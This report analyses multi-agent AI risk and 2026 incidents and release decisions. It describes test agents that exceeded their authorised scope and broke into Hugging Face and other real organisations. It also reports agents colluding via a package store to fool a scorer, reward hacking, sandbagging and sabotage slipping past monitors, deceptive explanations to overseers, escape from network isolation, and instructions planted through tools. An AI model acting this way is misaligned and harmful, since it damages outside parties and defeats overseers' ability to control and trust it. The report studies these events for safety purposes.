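Agents can also spread a failure between firms that share no model or supplier. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist at Gradient Institute, told Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Each agent may pass its own tests and still accept a bad instruction from another agent it has reason to trust.

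The number of connections can matter more than the number of firms. Suppose each firm's agent exchanges work with agents at 20 other firms, and a compromised agent has a 4% chance of compromising each of them. On average, it compromises 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others. Each round of infection is smaller than the last, and the outbreak reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 firms in total.

If wider adoption raises the number of partners from 20 to 30, each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others on average. An outbreak can then grow to reach a few hundred of the 1,000 firms unless somebody stops it. If filtering incoming messages halved the chance of compromising each partner from 4% to 2%, the average would fall to 0.6 and a typical outbreak would reach two or three firms.

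A single firm can install such a filter on its own agents but cannot make the other 999 firms do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share. The tier largely determines who can act when something goes wrong.

#### One organisation in charge

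When one organisation controls every agent, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls singular governance, errors can still spread between agents. That report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

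The organisation in charge can deal with this without anyone else's agreement, because it controls both the agents and the place where they store their work. It can label each shared file with the agent that created it and the evidence behind it, and have agents check important facts against an outside source. In the AI Village, a label would have shown that Sonnet's file had no source.

#### Shared rules

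Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. A new danger is that agents may all react to the same signal without coordinating. Suppose 10,000 households use agents to find the cheapest electricity supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all 10,000 agents switch to it overnight. It cannot serve them all at that price, so it raises the price, and they all leave for the next cheapest supplier. The market becomes unstable even though each agent has done what its owner wanted.

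Automated trading contributed to a similar event in 2010, the Flash Crash, which temporarily removed roughly $1 trillion from the value of US shares. The crash shows how quickly automated decisions can reinforce one another, although the programs involved were not built on language models.

A household could make its own agent wait, but it would pay more for electricity without stabilising the market. The marketplace operator can require a delay before each switch takes effect, monitor how many agents are switching at once, and pause trading when the number passes a limit, as stock exchanges do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends delays because they give people and other agents time to respond. But if every switch takes effect exactly one day later, the 10,000 households still switch together. Spreading the switches over a month would limit them to about 330 a day and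 let the supplier adjust its price gradually, though households would lose some of the savings they bought the agents to find.

#### No common authority

In open environments, agents deal with strangers on the internet, and no single authority sets rules for everyone. Agents often rely on tools from public directories, such as a currency converter or a legal search tool. An attacker who takes over a popular tool can make it return the expected answer along with a hidden instruction, such as a request to send the agent's data to another address. Agents at dozens of firms that have never dealt with one another may then receive the same instruction on the same day.

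People have already tried to spread instructions this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. The report also cites AISI research on public tools for agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents that miss the same kind of flaw could introduce it into many tools, though AI authorship alone doesn't make a tool unsafe.

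One remedy is for publishers to sign each tool with a cryptographic code that proves where it came from. The directory can then withdraw a compromised tool, and agents can refuse any tool without a valid signature. A signature does not prove that a tool is safe, since a publisher can sign a harmful tool or lose control of the signing key. Firms should therefore also have their agents treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions.

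These measures protect the firms that adopt them, but nobody can stop an outbreak everywhere. The operator of one directory can remove a tool from it, but copies remain in others. According to Gradient Institute, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint shutdown, and an operator that ordered one might not have legal protection for the disruption it caused. Governments are better placed than firms to organise this planning and provide legal protection.

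Firms can also enter the open tier without deciding to. A company may build a customer service agent for people and test it on people. Once customers send their own agents to claim refunds, the company's agent deals with unknown systems that nobody tested it against. The company may not find out, because it has no reliable way to make an agent identify itself.

### Whether firms should use different models

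Spreading 1,000 firms across several models would limit how many firms a single fault could affect. In the example of the shared fault, suppose five models each serve 200 firms, and each model has a 0.01% yearly chance of a fault that affects all its users. Suppose also that a failure costs £5 million per firm when 200 firms fail together and £20 million per firm when all 1,000 do. The last row of the table assumes that a fifth of each model's risk comes from a weakness common to all five.

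| Arrangement | Yearly chance that 200 firms fail together | Yearly chance that all 1,000 fail together | Average yearly cost of joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 0.01% | £2.0m |
| Five models with unrelated faults | 0.05% | Almost zero | £0.5m |
| Five models with some faults in common | 0.04% | 0.002% | £0.8m |

Using five models makes at least one joint failure about four or five times as likely, but each joint failure usually affects far fewer firms. This is worthwhile only if total damage grows faster than the number of firms that fail. If each firm's failure cost £1 million regardless of how many others failed, all three arrangements would have the same average cost.

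The benefit also depends on how good the other models are. When the five models share some faults, using them saves £1.2 million a year compared with using a single model. But 800 firms have had to switch from the first model to others that may make more mistakes of their own. If each separate failure costs £1 million, the saving disappears if those firms' yearly risk of failing alone rises from 0.09% to more than 0.24%. This calculation leaves out any capability gain the firms lose by using a weaker model.

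Kim and colleagues found a similar conflict between accuracy and diversity when they simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

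The effect on applicants depended on what Kim and colleagues measured. When each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. In a second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the employers used the same model. The strongest applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

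A hiring mistake is much less serious than a payment system failing across a country, so these results are weak evidence about cases where the damage is severe. They still show that a rule requiring diversity could make firms worse off if it pushed them towards poorer models. Diversity can also make systems harder to manage, as the FSB warns for institutions with too many providers, and staff who have to understand five agents may supervise each of them less well.

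Mixing models inside one firm may not stop errors from spreading either. The agents in the AI Village came from different developers and still accepted the invented list. Gradient Institute concludes from this case that diversity can weaken a chain of errors without preventing it. A second model is more useful as a checker if it works from the original evidence, because it may repeat the first model's mistake if it sees only that model's summary.

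The case for diversity is therefore strongest in services that people cannot do without for even a day, such as payments, hospitals and electricity. A government could check how many firms in each of these sectors depend on one model or cloud provider, and limit that share if the remaining firms could not take over their work. Elsewhere, firms may do better to use the best available model and prepare for its failure. Open-weight models, which firms can download and run on their own computers, could be a backup because they would keep working if the main supplier's service went down. A firm that relies on a second online provider should check whether that provider has spare capacity, because many other firms may switch to it at the same time.

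## Incident reports from 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into the computers of real organisations. Several developers then published detailed accounts, which show how the limits on an agent fail in practice and how long people take to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

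The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they all used the same internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

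Before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. Most hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned a perfect score without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

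OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to test the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that customers' agents get. OpenAI had monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents for some time, but had paid less attention to research runs like these.

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also broke into a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used the account of someone at another company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

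Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before July 11.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
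|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, and took the store offline |
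| July 6–7 | | OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter access and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out, and announced the attack on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents with the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to suspect its own agents, and it needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the link. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left, and Hugging Face told them it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. OpenAI took even longer to shut down the research model. It believed it had stopped every run of that model family by July 23, but found another version and shut it down on July 29.

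The most instructive failure is the responders' decision on June 27 to let the test continue. The monitoring had worked, and they knew that agents were using the package store as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

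OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and tests, put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, and begun writing rules on who may halt a run. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it knowing what to look for, and an alert that reached its staff on June 27, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

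Another change addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Somebody must therefore justify continuing, whereas in June somebody had to justify stopping. A firm that uses agents could adopt the same default, but it would lose some working time to false alarms and would need to plan how to operate while the agents were off.

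### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation.

In all six runs, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had set no limits on where they could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

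| Model | How it reached outsiders | Harm | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real company's website | It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a booby-trapped software package for the fictional company to install | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used one security company's credentials to get further in | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
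| An internal research model (one run) | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic found them. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A wider search then found an older case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January, and that Anthropic did not discover this until August.

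Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson traced the Meta incident to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The OpenAI incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had also hacked three companies.

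The cases at Irregular were a common-cause failure, since a weakness at one supplier exposed outsiders to models from three rival developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that its environments had internet access by mistake and that some models took offensive action in the real world as a result. The company told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment.

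Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test runs continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. It thinks the models might never have gone onto the internet if their instructions had listed which systems were part of the exercise.

SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that there had been a delay in reporting the incident. A portal's owner cannot look for other damage, or warn anyone whose information was in the files, until it learns of the incident.

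### Whether the agents had aims of their own

Most accounts agree that the agents were pursuing the score they had been set. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives this explanation for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no evidence that a model had a goal of its own. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe that the companies they attacked were part of the simulation.

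Anthropic's explanation fits only part of its evidence. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account and publish its package. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders in AISI's July exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that exercise had given it internet access on purpose, so a false statement about the connection cannot be the whole cause.

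Clearer instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the limits of their task and ignored them. Their instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag, and many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

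OpenAI and METR differ over what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many seeking both. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, which OpenAI used as a proxy for hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) can therefore call their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" even though they never stopped trying to pass.

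It is harder to explain why the agents did so much for one another. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to send back information about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Several thought they could no longer pass, so they may have felt they had little to lose. They had also learned teamwork in training, and the habit may have carried over. Whatever the reason, this was diversion, the use of an agent's computing capacity for an unauthorised task instead of the owner's work. In the two days before the attack, most message board activity went into joint projects to fool the scorer.

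OpenAI found early signs of this behaviour in the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run. The model seems to have learned a general habit of looking for a way round any obstacle, including those people had put there deliberately. This is a misaligned objective that applies to more than one test, but it is still a long way from a plan to gain power.

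The damage to Hugging Face was the same under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the models misunderstood their situation, accurate instructions should help. If training rewarded them for breaking limits, the developer has to fix the faulty exercises and train the habit out, because an agent with that habit could also break a customer's limits.

### How often this happens

The Hugging Face figures support at least three different rates of participation in the attack. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents that joined was below 4%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The agents were also influencing one another, so the 700 that joined are closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions.

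Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it came across a real company's systems. Measuring how often models left outsiders alone when they had the opportunity would require counting only the runs in which they came across such systems. AISI gave all its agents live access, and about one run in 12 led to unsanctioned actions. The difference in opportunity probably explains much of the gap between the two rates, though the tests differed in other ways too.

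The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the behaviour occurs in agents from more than one company. However, a collection of cases can't establish how often the behaviour occurs without the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

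The number of known incidents also depends on who has looked for them. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and announced it, which helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the organisations that Anthropic contacted, most of these cases might still be unknown. A rise in reports during 2026 could therefore mean that agents misbehaved more, that developers searched harder, or both.

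### Tests without the usual safeguards

The agents in the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents ran without some of the protections that customers get. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software of its commercial products, agents attacked the surrounding systems less than 1% as often. Anthropic says its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies sell the products they are vouching for, and OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary.

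OpenAI's figure, if right, applies only to OpenAI's own products. A firm that builds an agent on the same model with its own software and brief instructions may get much less protection. The firm would also give the agent access that a test is supposed to withhold, such as working passwords and a connection to suppliers, so the agent could do harm without breaking out of anything. The incidents are better evidence of what these models can do when other safeguards fail than of how often a customer's agent would do it.

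### Companies that investigate themselves

Almost everything known about the early warnings at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood provide the closest thing to an outside check, and they took no payment. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed the list of seven questions with them. Their review did not cover the events of May, how OpenAI handled the alerts, or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out.

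METR depends on good relations with developers, and it acknowledges that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

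The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the research model, which the company had locked away after the attack. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

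## Release decisions of 2026 and legal rules on reach

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how many organisations should get models this good at breaking into computers. Two dangers could justify holding a model back. A customer might misuse it to attack someone, or people might lose control of it because it acts outside its limits unprompted. The last column of the table gives the decision method that each choice implies, which is an interpretation because the companies described their choices in other terms.

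| Decision | Expected gain | Who got access | Main danger | Implied method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Misuse | Weighing, then stages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The same, plus general work | Everyone for Fable 5 and trusted partners for Mythos 5, then nobody, then a small group for Mythos 5 only | Misuse | A limit set by the government |
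| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | General work and software repair | About 20 customers at first | Misuse | A stage requested by the government |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Faster office work, programming and research | Paying users, with advanced hacking work for testers only | Both | A limit on the remaining risk, then stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not public | Nobody outside OpenAI | Loss of control | A limit on behaviour |

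### Mythos Preview and its first fifty users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

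An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was a sensible place to start, because when the maintainers of shared software such as Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Limiting access to about fifty well-chosen organisations could plausibly deliver much of the defensive gain while giving very few people the means to attack.

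Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card, which describes the model and its tests, that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The company also thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. It weighed the danger of helping attackers against the benefit of wider use, rather than applying a fixed limit, and held the model back because it judged the danger greater.

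Anthropic had considered control earlier, when it decided whether its own staff could use the model. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got access on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A one-day review can catch a model that misbehaves often, but Anthropic later found break-ins in its records at a rate of about one in 23,500 runs. A review would need tens of thousands of test runs to have a good chance of catching behaviour that rare.

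Anthropic's policy ties the publication of a risk assessment to deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own deadline. Anthropic published the assessment with the April announcement, but by then many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If a rule takes effect at deployment, a developer needs to say whether limited partner access counts as deployment.

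### What vetting customers can do

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among their sectors.

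Choosing customers this carefully works better against misuse than against loss of control. As an invented example, suppose 1% of organisations would misuse a model if anyone could buy it, and vetting reduces this to 0.1%. Suppose also that the model seriously exceeds its limits at one organisation in 1,000 each year, whoever the customer is.

| | 5,000 organisations, no vetting | 200 vetted organisations |
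|---|---|---|
| Organisations that misuse the model | 50 | 0.2 |
| Serious failures of control a year | 5 | 0.2 |

The narrower release cuts misuse 250-fold but failures of control only 25-fold, in line with the number of organisations, because vetting gives the developer information only about the customers, not the model. The vetted customers also include electricity and water suppliers, where a failure could do more harm than at an average firm. If failures at the vetted customers did 25 times as much damage on average as those under the wider release, the narrower release would leave the expected damage from loss of control unchanged.

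Mythos Preview's partners were meant to use it to look for flaws in software, which requires fewer permissions than running a power station. The example is a warning for later releases, when the same customers may want an agent to repair live equipment.

### Limits imposed from Washington

On June 9, Anthropic launched its next model in two versions. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, and released Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, only to trusted partners. Anthropic still considered the alignment risk very low, but noted that selling Fable 5 to everyone opened new pathways to harm.

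Part of the case for selling Fable 5 widely was a contest to find "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get round a model's safeguards. Claims Journal (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. That is good evidence for a small release but weaker evidence for a large one. Finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. If the public spent 10,000 hours a day trying, that would mean up to 30 a day. Most of the public is less skilled than paid testers, so the true number should be much lower, but a developer still needs more testing for a wider release.

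The test also checked for something broader than the government's concern. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards for certain security tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

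Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. This decision is easier to defend if the danger depends on reach as well as on the model, since a few vetted users of a strong model may be less dangerous than millions of users of the same model behind a faulty barrier. However, many specialists didn't accept that there was a real fault. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action.

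OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 returned and limited it to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. The press report says the Trump administration approved them. OpenAI called them trusted partners and said it had told the government about their participation. It said it had started with a limited preview at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

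OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, which would have allowed a wide release. The restriction came from a separate government judgement. An executive order signed earlier in June had set up a voluntary process to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished designing it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

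Her complaint has merit even if the restrictions were right. The best argument for letting a government set the limit is that it can count the harm to outsiders that a developer ignores. But developers can prepare for a limit only if they know what it is, and voters can't tell whether officials treated two rivals alike unless the officials state the test they used.

### Astra's wide release and its narrow exception

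OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". A model reaches this level in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level. In one expert test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page.

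OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model passed 41.4% of a set of business tasks, compared with 18.1% for Sol. On a test of general computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But the two were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9, on a broad index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. How much capability a firm gains from the new model therefore depends heavily on which test most resembles its own work.

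OpenAI considered misuse and unauthorised actions by the model separately, and released Astra because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This standard limits the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model of any capability can meet it if the developer thinks the safeguards are good enough. The decision therefore depends on how well anyone can measure the safeguards.

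Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model. If attempts were independent, someone who made 12 would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch what the model lets through, including automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

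OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unauthorised actions. It checks the reasoning and actions of every agent customers run on Astra and can stop an agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the monitor's weakness. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that the model did this on instruction and breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is reassuring about how often the monitor will be needed, but a second layer matters most if a model has learned to hide a misaligned objective.

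The monitor also offsets some of the gain by interrupting work. In ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, it may pause a flagged task for the user to review. When a firm's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. If a firm runs its invoice agent overnight, a false alarm at 1am could hold up every payment until staff arrive. OpenAI expects to reduce such interruptions as it adjusts the system.

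OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra on September 3 and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". Administrators at large companies had to switch it on for their staff, so someone in each firm had to decide whether to allow it. The model refused advanced security tasks, such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, except for a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

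The general rollout was too quick to work as much of a test. A stage of a few days can reveal frequent faults, but it would miss a problem that customers notice only when they reconcile their accounts at the end of the month. The stages for advanced hacking work had no fixed dates, which left OpenAI more room to respond to what it learned.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

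Of these decisions, this is the clearest example of one based on control. It suggests a limit on what a model tends to do, whereas the earlier decisions mostly concerned what a model could help people do. Commercial interests also favoured it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the original Astra never exceeded its scope in a test designed around the Hugging Face attack. A good result for one version is evidently weak evidence about the next, even when both have the same name.

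The same problem had already disrupted training at OpenAI, which disclosed on November 18 that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after an internal research model got round its network isolation. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that OpenAI now requires the environments where it trains such models to be isolated from the internet.

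### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' unreleased models could be sold safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these models gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, some wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

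The sources are anonymous and their accounts reached the public through one outlet, so the accounts are better evidence of a dispute than of how the models behave. Neither company denied the concern in its published reply. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and OpenAI as saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

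Internal use of a model is also deployment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used "heavily" in August for coding, agentic work and generating data, although the company had no plans to sell it. Only Anthropic used the model, but Anthropic also builds the next generation of models. The company has analysed how a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. An agent that did this at an AI developer could pass a fault on to every later customer.

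Nor does an internal model affect only its owner, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Keeping a model inside the company that developed it removes most of the danger of misuse by outsiders, though employees could still misuse it and thieves could steal it. There are also fewer copies to monitor, and one company can switch them all off. But outsiders have less chance to find the model's faults, and the developer gets all of the capability gain while other organisations still bear some of the risk. Both developers now check models before wide internal use, and OpenAI's alignment evaluation can block that use.

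Business Today describes a compromise under consideration, in which the companies would offer the strongest models only through particular applications, such as mathematics, science or business software. This could suit mathematics very well, because a computer can often check a proof without anyone having to trust the system that wrote it, and a service that returns only proofs needs no access to anyone's bank account. Business software is a harder case because its value usually comes from letting the agent act.

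### Safety policies that changed during the year

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are voluntary, and both changed or were changing in 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | AI compresses two years of progress in AI research into one | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help |
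| Basis for going ahead | An overall judgement of risk, published in regular reports | A judgement that safeguards sufficiently reduce severe harm |
| Change in 2026 | New version in February | Rewriting under way in August |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". The February version still requires it to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. This assessment can consider more evidence, including a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. It also gives the company more discretion, and Anthropic concedes that its judgements increasingly rest on trends and the subjective reports of its staff, because Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many of its objective tests.

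These documents use the word "catastrophic" for very different events. In its own policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. For legal compliance, the company uses a definition that includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. An accident that cost $1.2 billion would be catastrophic under the second definition, but Stix and colleagues would class it as a Deviation, too small to count as loss of control.

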